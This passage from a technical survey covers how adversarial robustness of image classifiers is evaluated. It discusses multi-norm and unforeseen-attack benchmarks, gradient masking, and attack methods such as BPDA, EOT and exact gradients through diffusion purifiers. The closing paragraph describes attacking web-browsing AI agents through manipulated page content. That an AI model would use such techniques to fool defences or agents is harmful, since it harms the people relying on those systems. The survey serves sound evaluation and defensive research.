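Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, argue that splitting the budget makes the attacker unrealistically weak, since a slightly rotated picture with faint noise looks the same to a person as one without the noise. Their attacker moves the picture first and then spends the full ℓ∞ budget on the result. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any shift in the model's output under attack. These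 are the results, in per cent, at the stronger of their two penalty settings:

| Trained against | ℓ∞ | Rotation and shift | Union | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The worse of the two | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Both at once | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| A random choice of all three | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

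Here the ℓ∞-trained network did worse against rotations and shifts than an undefended one (18.5% versus 25.9%), whereas Tramèr and Boneh had found a slight improvement. The two experiments used different training methods and searched the rotations differently, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Either way, an ℓ∞ defence gives little or no protection against rotated images.

Training against the union didn't make a network robust to the combination either. The network trained on the worse of the two changes has the best union accuracy in the table, but it classifies only 14.3% of pictures correctly when the attacker applies both. Varying the kind of change during training more than doubled that figure, to about a third, and lowered union accuracy by less than one point. That is still far below the 76% classified correctly under a rotation or shift alone.

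### Carry-over that a better attack removes

A model can also score well against an unfamiliar attack because the attack is weak. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network seemed to resist ℓ1 changes well, with 66.9% accuracy against their own gradient-based ℓ1 attack. The Pointwise Attack, which uses only the model's decisions, cut this to 15.0%. Against all the ℓ1 attacks together, accuracy was 12.1%, slightly below the undefended network's 12.4%, so the protection had not carried over to ℓ1 changes.

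The cause was gradient masking, in which a defence hides or distorts the gradient that attacks follow while the harmful inputs still exist. Some filters in the network's first layer had learned to output zero until a pixel's brightness passed 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST picture have brightness 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push them past that threshold, so the filters are a real defence against ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels well past 0.3 and switch the filters on. But the filters contribute nothing to the gradient below the threshold, so following the gradient doesn't reveal which pixels to push.

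Joint training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes also led to gradient masking. The best jointly trained network had a union accuracy of 52.4%, while networks trained on a single kind of change each reached at least 71.8% on that kind. Carry-over figures from gradient-based attacks alone are therefore upper estimates, including those in the two larger studies that follow.

### ImageNet-UA and attacks that nobody trained against

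Tests with two or three kinds of change don't show how a model performs against a change its developer never considered. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA to measure this. It uses 100 classes of ImageNet and six attacks that developers are asked not to train on. One makes ℓ1 changes, the elastic attack warps the picture, the JPEG attack alters its compressed form, and the other three add fog, snowflakes or a striped texture known as Gabor noise. In each case, the attacker optimises the change to cause an error, which makes even fog an effective attack, although random fog has little effect on a classifier.

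Raw accuracies under such different attacks are hard to compare, because an attack can be mild at one size and overwhelming at another. Kang and colleagues therefore attack a model at six sizes, ε₁ to ε₆, and compare it with a reference. The reference accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best that adversarial training against attack A itself achieves at size ε. The score for one attack, called UAR, is

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)],

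where Acc is the accuracy of the model under test. The mUAR is the mean of the UAR scores for the six held-out attacks.

A UAR is a percentage of the reference accuracy, so it is higher than the model's actual accuracy. For ℓ∞ changes, the six reference accuracies run from 84.6% at the smallest size to 12.9% at the largest, with a mean of 60.5%, so a UAR of 72.1 corresponds to a mean accuracy of 43.6%. The attacks also aim for a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, so the scores are somewhat higher than they would be if any error counted.

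Here are the scores for networks that Kang and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes, with budgets on a brightness scale from 0 to 255:

| Training and budget | Accuracy, no attack | UAR for ℓ∞ | UAR for ℓ2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
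| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 150 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| ℓ2, 300 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| ℓ2, 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| ℓ2, 1200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Stronger ℓ∞ training improves robustness to both ℓ∞ and unforeseen attacks up to a perturbation budget of 4. Raising the budget further, from 4 to 32, increases the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowers the score on unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would see steady progress over most of that range and miss the decline.

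The decline seems to come from specialising in ℓ∞ changes, not from the heavily trained network being a worse classifier in general. Its accuracy without an attack also drops, from 83.9% to 70.8%, but the network with the largest ℓ2 budget lost even more of that accuracy and kept an mUAR of 50.5.

The same table contains the best evidence that robustness does carry over. Training against ℓ2 changes alone raises the mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7. Except for fog, scores improve substantially on every held-out attack, including warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like a small ℓ2 change. Even the over-specialised ℓ∞ network scores 31.8, more than twice the undefended network's score. Defenders who can't predict the attack are much better off with some kind of adversarial training than with none.

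Training against one attack still protects against others much less well than training against them directly. For every attack, networks trained against that attack scored above 80, and often above 90. Joint training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes hardly narrowed the gap, raising the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9 with twice the computing power. Joint ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training made networks less robust than ℓ1 training alone. At its largest budget, joint training scored 44 against ℓ∞ changes and 62 against ℓ1 changes, while ℓ1 training alone, at the same ℓ1 budget, scored 59 and 87.

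A model can gain some protection without training on any attacks. AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a standard network's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Pre-training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. These gains are uneven. AugMix more than doubled the snow score, from 11.9 to 24.7, but left the JPEG score at 1.8.

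### MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench, the 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tests 16 CIFAR-10 models from many research groups against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The nine types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, colour shifts, two kinds of warping, two JPEG attacks, and changes limited by LPIPS, a distance measure meant to match human perception. None of the models was trained on all nine types.

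Its main score, the competitiveness ratio, again compares a model with a specialist. For each attack and strength, Dai and colleagues divide the model's accuracy by that of a small network trained on exactly that attack, and multiply by 100. They report the mean and the minimum of these ratios. Among the 16 models, the best mean was 67.76 and the best minimum was 3.30.

The minimum means that every model does worse than random guessing under at least one attack. The specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.30 means the model's accuracy is 3.3% or less. Guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, whether or not the picture has been altered. The test is severe because one bad result in 180 decides it and some of the attacks are much larger than any the models trained for. The ℓ∞ changes go up to about 0.1, three times the usual training budget of 8/255. But a specialist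 faces attacks of the same strength, so a very low ratio doesn't just mean that the attack was impossible to resist.

The mean scores are more favourable. The second-placed model, at 65.44, had trained only on ℓ2 changes, plus a million synthetic images. It beat a model of the same architecture that had trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes without the extra images, which scored 63.54. So better training data can make up for seeing fewer kinds of attack, at least on average. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues found that extra synthetic data raised the mean ratio to 69.14 but left the minimum about the same.

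Architecture also mattered. Among four residual networks of increasing depth, the two smaller ones generally did better, with higher ratios than the two larger ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit to the kinds of attack they train on. Earlier work had found that size helps against a single, known ℓp attack, so a design choice that improves robustness to the training attack may not improve robustness to others.

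Warping was the weak point for nearly every model. The best ratio was 38.48 for elastic attacks and 50.35 for the other warping attack. None of the three models with the highest overall means achieved either ratio.

### Union accuracy in 2026

All of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and training methods have improved since. The improvement in union accuracy has been modest. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, add a term to adversarial training that reduces correlations among a network's weights. They compare it with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using the same small architecture and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, in per cent, was:

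| Method | ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ2 0.5, ℓ1 12 | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1.5, ℓ1 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein (2022) | 55.4 | 25.5 |
| Tramèr and Boneh (2019) | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| Jiang and Singh (2024) | 59.1 | 37.1 |
| Jin and colleagues (2026) | 59.9 | 37.5 |

Seven years of work on this problem gained 3.5 points at the smaller budgets and 1.9 at the larger ones. In every row, the union accuracy is within 0.1 points of the model's lowest accuracy against a single kind of change, so pictures that survive the hardest of the three kinds nearly always survive the other two. Improving union accuracy therefore depends on improving accuracy against the kind of change the model resists least, which is ℓ1 at the budgets in the first column and ℓ2 at those in the second.

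In *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), routers at a few layers of the network instead send each input to one of four experts: one chosen for accuracy on unaltered pictures and one for each of the three distance measures. Union accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it was 39.65%, compared with 37.52%. Using experts at five layers instead of three raised union accuracy to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on the ImageNet classes.

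These union accuracies may be too high. Zhang and Wang also built an ℓ∞ attack for this design. The attack steers the router towards the ℓ1 expert and that expert towards a wrong answer. Accuracy under this attack was 14.58% on CIFAR-100, lower than the union accuracy they report. If the attack kept to the same ℓ∞ budget and the figure is for the whole model's answers, the true union accuracy is at most 14.58%. The design would then no longer beat the earlier methods, unless attacks built for those methods lowered their scores too.

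The same experiment shows that the more fragile model can score higher on standard tests. Zhang and Wang normally admit an expert only if its weakest score is within 2 points of the best available. When they relaxed this limit to 10 points on ImageNet, accuracy rose slightly against ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes and from 41.96% to 47.53% against ℓ∞ changes. But accuracy under the attack on the router fell from 38.18% to 15.67%.

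### What carries over, and whether rankings survive

Robustness carries over best between pixel changes limited by different norms. Training on ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes protects well against ℓ∞ changes, while heavy ℓ∞ training protects poorly against the others. Containment doesn't explain this asymmetry in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, where neither perturbation set contains the other. Little robustness carries over between pixel changes and movements of the picture, and training against one can reduce robustness to the other. Against a broad mix of unfamiliar attacks, a well-chosen defence can reasonably be expected to perform about half as well as defences trained for each specific attack, and to fail almost completely against at least one attack.

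A ranking can survive even if the scores drop, so it needs a separate check. The 13 networks in the ImageNet-UA table form 78 pairs. Ranking them by their ℓ∞ score and then by their mUAR reverses the order of 19 pairs, about a quarter. Most of the agreement comes from comparing weak networks with strong ones. Among the seven networks with an ℓ∞ score above 72, the order reverses in 15 of 21 pairs (two of them by 0.2 points or less). The ℓ∞ score therefore separated undefended or lightly defended networks from robust ones, but it was worse than chance at ranking the robust ones.

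These networks come from a sweep of training budgets, which probably produces more reversals than a random collection of published models would. But in other experiments, reversals also tend to occur among the top-ranked models. In MultiRobustBench, the three models with the best worst-case results ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on the mean. In the experiment by Rowe and colleagues, the network with the best union accuracy was less than half as accurate as the second-best network when the attacker combined both changes.

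The four methods compared by Jin and colleagues rank in the same order by union accuracy at both sets of budgets. Their order against a single kind of change is less stable. The method with the lowest union accuracy at the larger budgets (25.5%) had the highest accuracy of the four against ℓ1 changes (52.9%).

### Scores that need no attack

Running 180 attacks on a model takes a lot of compute, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Some researchers have therefore looked for a score they can compute from the model and some data, without running any attacks. If such a score measured robustness in general, evaluators would not need to specify the attacker.

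CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates the smallest change that could alter a model's answer. For an image x, let g(x) be the model's score for its chosen label minus its score for the runner-up. If g can change by at most L per unit of distance, no change to x smaller than g(x)/L can alter the answer. CLEVER estimates L by computing gradients at random points around x and extrapolating from the largest ones.

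No attack takes place, but L depends on how one measures distance, so the threat comes back in through the choice of measure. The strong-feature and summing classifiers from the stylised task show how much this matters, because L is known exactly for both:

- **Summing classifier.** Its typical margin is 200. Moving all 10,000 features by one unit each changes the sum by 10,000, so L is 10,000 under ℓ∞ and the smallest harmful change is 0.02. Under ℓ1, L is 1 and the smallest harmful change is 200.
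- **Strong-feature classifier.** Its margin is 1 and L is 1 under both measures, so the smallest harmful change is 1 either way.

The strong-feature classifier is therefore 50 times as robust as the summing classifier by ℓ∞, but the summing classifier is 200 times as robust by ℓ1. Even with perfect estimates, the ranking would reverse between the two norms. CLEVER also does not apply to fog or rotations, since it covers only ℓp changes, as Kang and colleagues point out. They add that gradient masking can make its results misleading. If the sampled gradients are close to zero, as they can be for a network that ignores pixels below a threshold, L appears small and the model appears safe.

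Song and colleagues introduced the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI) in 2025. It is a ratio, computed from a network's internal representations of images, that reflects how well separated the classes are. It doesn't require a distance measure on the input. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that RDI takes about a thirtieth of the time of a PGD test. Talluri compared it with full AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and found a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, 0.81 means that the rankings disagree on roughly one pair in ten.

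Such agreement makes RDI useful for predicting the result of that test, but not a measure of robustness to attacks in general. A score that depends only on the model and the data ranks any two models in the same order for every attack. The two CIFAR-10 specialists trained by Tramèr and Boneh swap ranks between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, so any such score ranks them wrongly for one of the two. Talluri's own tests with several kinds of perturbation found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness in leading models, and agreement with a ranking for one kind of perturbation doesn't measure that gap.

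RDI could still save time as a first filter, since a model that scores badly on it may not be worth a full set of attacks. But the evidence covers only convolutional networks. Talluri lists applying RDI to vision transformers and language models as an open problem, because their internal representations have a different geometry.

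## What a failed attack shows

No attack-free score can yet replace attacks, so evaluators have to run attacks and interpret the ones that fail. An attack on a picture can fail because the model labels everything in the perturbation set correctly, or because the search missed the pictures that the model gets wrong. The evaluator sees the same result in both cases, a correctly labeled picture.

Only a success is conclusive. An attack tries only part of the perturbation set, so for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture, the accuracy measured under attack a satisfies

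Acc_a ≥ 1 − R(f; S),

where the right-hand side is the true robust accuracy. A measured accuracy of 60% means "60% or less", and the true figure could be zero.

A failed attack shows little when the search is crude. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. An evaluator who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

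### The best attack for each input

Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures correctly, and two attacks search the same perturbation set. One attack finds adversarial examples for pictures 1 to 4, and the other for pictures 5 to 8. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone. Together, the attacks find adversarial examples for eight of the ten pictures, so robust accuracy is at most 20%. A developer who ran both attacks and reported the lower accuracy would still report 60%.

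Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore recommend taking the best attack for each input before averaging. Let c_a(x) be 1 if the model still labels x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

mean over x of [min over a of c_a(x)] ≤ min over a of [mean over x of c_a(x)].

In the example, the left-hand side is 20% and the right-hand side is 60%. Both are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the left-hand bound is always at least as tight as the right-hand one.

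Union accuracy is calculated similarly, but it combines different perturbation sets, so the attacker can make more kinds of changes. Here both attacks search the same set, so combining them only improves the estimate of a single quantity.

Carlini and colleagues note that, in practice, the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-input worst case. Adding attacks helps only if they search differently. Running both PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, for example, adds little because the Basic Iterative Method is PGD without the random starting point. Taking the worst case per input also prevents two defences from appearing to switch rank between a weak attack and a strong one under the same threat model.

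### Shattered gradients

Many attacks fail because of gradient masking. The MNIST network that ignored pixels below a threshold had learned to mask its gradients by accident. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable, and they distinguish three forms: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

A defence shatters the gradient when it includes a step whose gradient is missing or wrong, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, and a classifier then labels a one-pixel picture "light" if the rounded value is above 0.55. The classifier's loss for that label grows smoothly as the rounded value falls. The picture has brightness 0.62, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.10. A tiny change leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the gradient through the whole system is zero and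 PGD stays where it started. But a brightness of 0.54 is within the attacker's budget, rounds to 0.5 and gets the wrong label.

The repair is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, to see how the model responds, but substitutes a smooth stand-in for the awkward step when computing the gradient. If the defence g returns roughly the picture it received, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker then uses

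∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.6 and learns that a darker value helps the attack. With a step of 0.04, the attack moves to 0.58, which still rounds to 0.6, and then to 0.54, where it succeeds.

BPDA must use the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack was useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD, because each step is only approximately right.

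### Stochastic gradients

Other defences randomly change the picture or the network each time they classify a picture. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the model for only one random draw. A step that helps against that draw may do nothing against the next, so the attack doesn't make steady progress.

Attackers deal with this by averaging, a method known as expectation over transformation, or EOT. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the expected output equals the expected gradient,

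∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

so the attacker can draw several transformations at every step, compute a gradient for each and follow the mean.

One defence tested in the 2018 study enlarged each 299-pixel-wide picture to a random size and padded it with zeros to a width of 331. Its developers optimised their strongest attack against a small, fixed group of random patterns, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a larger range of patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one with EOT, and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted an attack on a picture as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong all ten times, so lucky draws don't explain the result.

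### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences pass an image through a network repeatedly, or run an optimisation loop, before classifying it. For computing gradients, this amounts to one extremely deep network. The gradient is a product with one factor per pass, so it can become so small or so large that it is little use to an attacker. Over 100 passes, shrinking by 10% each time leaves less than 0.003% of the gradient, while growing by 10% each time increases it almost 14,000-fold.

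An attacker can remove the loop from the gradient calculation by changing variables. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each picture with the nearest one that a generator network G can produce from a short list of numbers, z. The attacker can search over z instead of pixels. A perfect version of the defence would leave G(z) unchanged, since G can already produce it, so the attacker only needs the gradient through G and the classifier.

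Athalye and colleagues attacked an idealised Defense-GAN on MNIST, one that always finds the nearest picture its generator can produce. They found adversarial examples every time, with changes roughly one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier required. The real Defense-GAN finds the nearest picture only approximately, and this altered the adversarial examples enough to stop them working. A second attack, using BPDA, reduced the real defence's accuracy to 55%. This experiment doesn't show whether that 55% reflects real protection or a mediocre attack, but the success against the idealised version makes the defence's main idea hard to credit.

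### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, under the threat model specified in each paper.

| Method | What it does | Form of masking | Accuracy under the new attacks |
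|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags pictures by their distance from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
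| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Substitutes the nearest picture from a generator | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked pictures | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on pictures that attack an earlier model | None | 15% |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the datasets and budgets differ. The Defense-GAN figure, for example, is for handwritten digits only. The figures for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend are for the method alone, without the adversarial training that their developers also tried. The intrinsic-dimensionality method was proposed as a way to recognise adversarial examples and was not intended as a defence.

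All of these methods had done well in their developers' own tests, but those tests were poor evidence of robustness, for a range of reasons. Activation pruning's developers had used an attack with only one gradient step. PixelDefend's developers claimed 46% accuracy and thought that vanishing gradients and the computation required ruled out an attack on the complete system. BPDA avoided both obstacles and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

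The claims for the two methods based on adversarial training held up. Attacks on them succeeded on many pictures, about as often as the developers had reported. Athalye and colleagues note only of the first method that its developers had run all the usual checks for masking. This doesn't prove that 47% is the true robust accuracy, but it is much better evidence than a high score under an attack that never made progress.

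### Thermometer encoding, from 80% to 30%

Thermometer encoding is an especially clear case, because adding it to a good defence made the defence worse. The method compares each pixel's brightness with a series of thresholds and records a 1 for each threshold the brightness exceeds and a 0 for the rest. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Brightening the pixel to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, but brightening it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to 1. The gradient is therefore zero except at these jumps, where it doesn't exist.

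Ordinary PGD can't work on such an encoding, so the developers built their own attack and used it for both adversarial training and testing. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy with the developers' attack. For their own attack, they replaced each jump, on the backward pass only, with a ramp that stays at zero up to the threshold k/l and then equals x − k/l, where l is the number of levels. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50% at the same budget, so adding the encoding had lowered accuracy by some 20 points, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one. Without adversarial training, the network with the encoding had 50% accuracy under the developers' attack but 0% under the new one, so the encoding alone had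 no measurable benefit.

The developers could have known that 80% was too high. They had also tested the model on adversarial examples made on a different network, one with adversarial training but no encoding, and these lowered its accuracy to 67%. An attacker with white-box access can use the same examples, so the model's true robust accuracy could not be above 67%.

### Signs that the attack is at fault

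The 67% result exposed the problem because the strongest possible attacks must obey certain inequalities. When measured results violate one, at least one attack is performing below its potential. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list the following signs:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker could have used the same method.
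- An attack with one gradient step beats an attack with many.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could simply swap in a picture from another class.
- Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, which means that the search had not finished.

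Some reported robustness figures cannot be right. An ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing at that budget. The Defense-GAN paper also reported an impossible result. Its attack had no limit on the ℓ2 change, yet it fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5% of the time.

Averages can hide cases where a weaker attack succeeds and a stronger one fails, so Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks picture by picture. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on even a modest number of pictures where PGD fails, something may be wrong with the gradient. Randomised defences weaken this check, because they tend to defeat gradient-free attacks too. Against such a defence, the evaluator can fix the random draw and attack again. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

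Passing every check doesn't establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues expect that completely ineffective defences exist that would satisfy their whole checklist.

How much a failed attack counts in a defence's favour depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the defence was bad. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a defence is as likely to be sound as unsound. If the attack would break 95% of unsound defences, its failure raises the probability of soundness from 50% to about 95%. If it would break only 30% of them, its failure raises the probability to just 59%. This is a good reason for the advice to try a new attack on defences already known to be broken, or on a model with a deliberate weakness, since an evaluator who doesn't has little idea how often the attack breaks unsound defences.

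### Diffusion purification

The errors seen with the 2018 defences and the thirteen that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke in 2020 have since recurred with diffusion purification, a newer and more sophisticated defence. It adds random noise to a picture, then removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. An ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model to restore a natural picture. DiffPure, a well-known version from 2022, reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

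An attacker has to handle the purifier's randomness and compute a gradient through about 100 denoising steps. Storing every intermediate result for that gradient takes more memory than a graphics processor has, so many evaluations used approximations. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most developers treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack, since it needs no gradient through the purifier.

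BPDA is a poor choice for attacking diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change clean pictures. Blurring and JPEG compression leave them almost unchanged, so the identity function is a reasonable stand-in for those steps. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean pictures substantially, so the identity function does not approximate them well.

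A technique called checkpointing makes exact gradients possible. The computer saves only the picture after each denoising step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. But *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports mistakes in earlier implementations. In one, rounding made the recomputed steps use slightly different time values from the originals. In a test on one picture at DiffPure's usual settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient. Implementations for guided purifiers, which use the original picture throughout denoising, left out the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance.

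Kassis and colleagues corrected these mistakes and compared their attack with published results for DiffPure and for GDMP, a guided purifier. All of the accuracies below, in per cent, are for CIFAR-10 with the same ℓ∞ budget and classifier architecture, and each final picture went through the purifier once:

| Gradient used by the attack | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| None through the purifier | – | 90.06 |
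| Identity stand-in (BPDA) | – | 75.59 |
| Memory-saving approximation (adjoint method) | 70.64 | – |
| Checkpointing, earlier implementation | 62.11 | – |
| Gradient of a purification with fewer steps | 48.28 | 24.53 |
| Checkpointing, corrected | 48.05 | 19.53 |

GDMP's apparent robustness ranges from 90% to 20% across the rows of its column, although the defence is the same in each. The corrected attack took only 10 optimisation steps, while some earlier attacks took up to 100. For DiffPure, however, its advantage over the shorter purification is negligible, and another method, DiffAttack, had already reached 46.88%. With 256 test pictures, differences of a percentage point or two mean nothing, but the fall from 70.64% to below 50% is far too large to be chance.

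### One purification or many

A successful attack on a randomised defence proves that the model can fail on a picture, but the next random draw may give the right answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same picture. One remedy is to purify each picture ten times at every step of the attack and count any error as a success for the attacker. Under this rule, and with a larger classifier, Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19% accuracy for DiffPure and 7.03% for GDMP.

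Those figures come from a strict test of the defence. An attack of up to 100 steps gives it many chances to fail, and some failures would happen without any attacker. Kassis and colleagues measured accuracy on unattacked pictures with one purification each (89.06% for DiffPure), so the drop to 17.19% reflects both the attack and the extra chances to fail. When the defence instead took a majority vote over ten purifications, DiffPure's accuracy was 39.45%, and with 128 purifications it was 47.72%.

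A separate check supports the middle of this range. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also computed exact gradients, but they saved the attacked images and tested them afterwards with fresh noise. They warn that stopping at the first error can overstate an attack's success. For DiffPure's type of purifier, they found 45.69% accuracy with one fresh purification and 42.75% when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications. The original 70.64% was therefore more than 20 points too high under any of these protocols. The exact gap depends on how many attempts the threat model gives the attacker.

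Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by perceptual similarity instead of an ℓ∞ budget. It left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even under majority voting. This is evidence that purification doesn't stop all inconspicuous changes, but it doesn't refute the ℓ∞ claim, because the attack uses a different perturbation set.

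### Agreement between broken attacks

Accuracy fell the most for *MimicDiffusion* (2023), whose purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers claimed 92.67% accuracy and called its performance "stable against different attack methods". But they computed gradients without the guidance, which was the only way the input could affect the answer. When Kassis and colleagues included it, they found 25.78% accuracy under a majority vote of 128 purifications, and 2.73% when a single error among the 128 counted as a successful attack.

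Gradient-based attacks that rely on the same broken gradient will all fail together, so stable results across them don't show that a model is robust. Taking the best attack for each input doesn't help, because every attack fails on the same inputs. A useful second attack has to be able to succeed when the first one's assumptions are wrong.

Researchers have also questioned whether purification removes the attacker's changes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws, a test similar to the check with fixed randomness. It concludes that the purifiers depend on chance to evade the attack and have little ability to remove the changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly reports that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and mostly smooth or redirect the changes.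 Kassis and colleagues go further and argue that an accurate gradient lets the attacker steer the diffusion model itself towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

### Purification in 2026

Developers still test new purifiers in different ways, even though better attacks are available. *NADD* (2026) acknowledges that the adjoint method's gradients are inexact but still uses it where computing full gradients is not feasible. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) apply a stricter standard in *TARO*. Their purifier repeatedly adjusts the picture through an optimisation loop, and they warn that an attack that skips the loop, or drops part of its gradient, tests an easier target than the real defence and can greatly inflate the robustness score. They report better robustness to ℓ∞ changes than earlier purifiers achieved, using attacks that include the loop, though ℓ2 changes remain harder to resist.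 This result is more credible than DiffPure's original one, but it is still an upper bound on robustness and comes from the defence's own developers.

Purification has also been applied to AI agents that browse the web from screenshots. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for such agents, including JPEG compression and added random noise, against an attacker who might control part of a page. The evaluation scores several altered versions of each page with fresh noise and takes the worst result. JPEG compression and one level of noise looked robust when the attacker didn't know about them. An attack that combined BPDA with averaging over noise, the 2018 fixes for failed attacks, removed most of that robustness.

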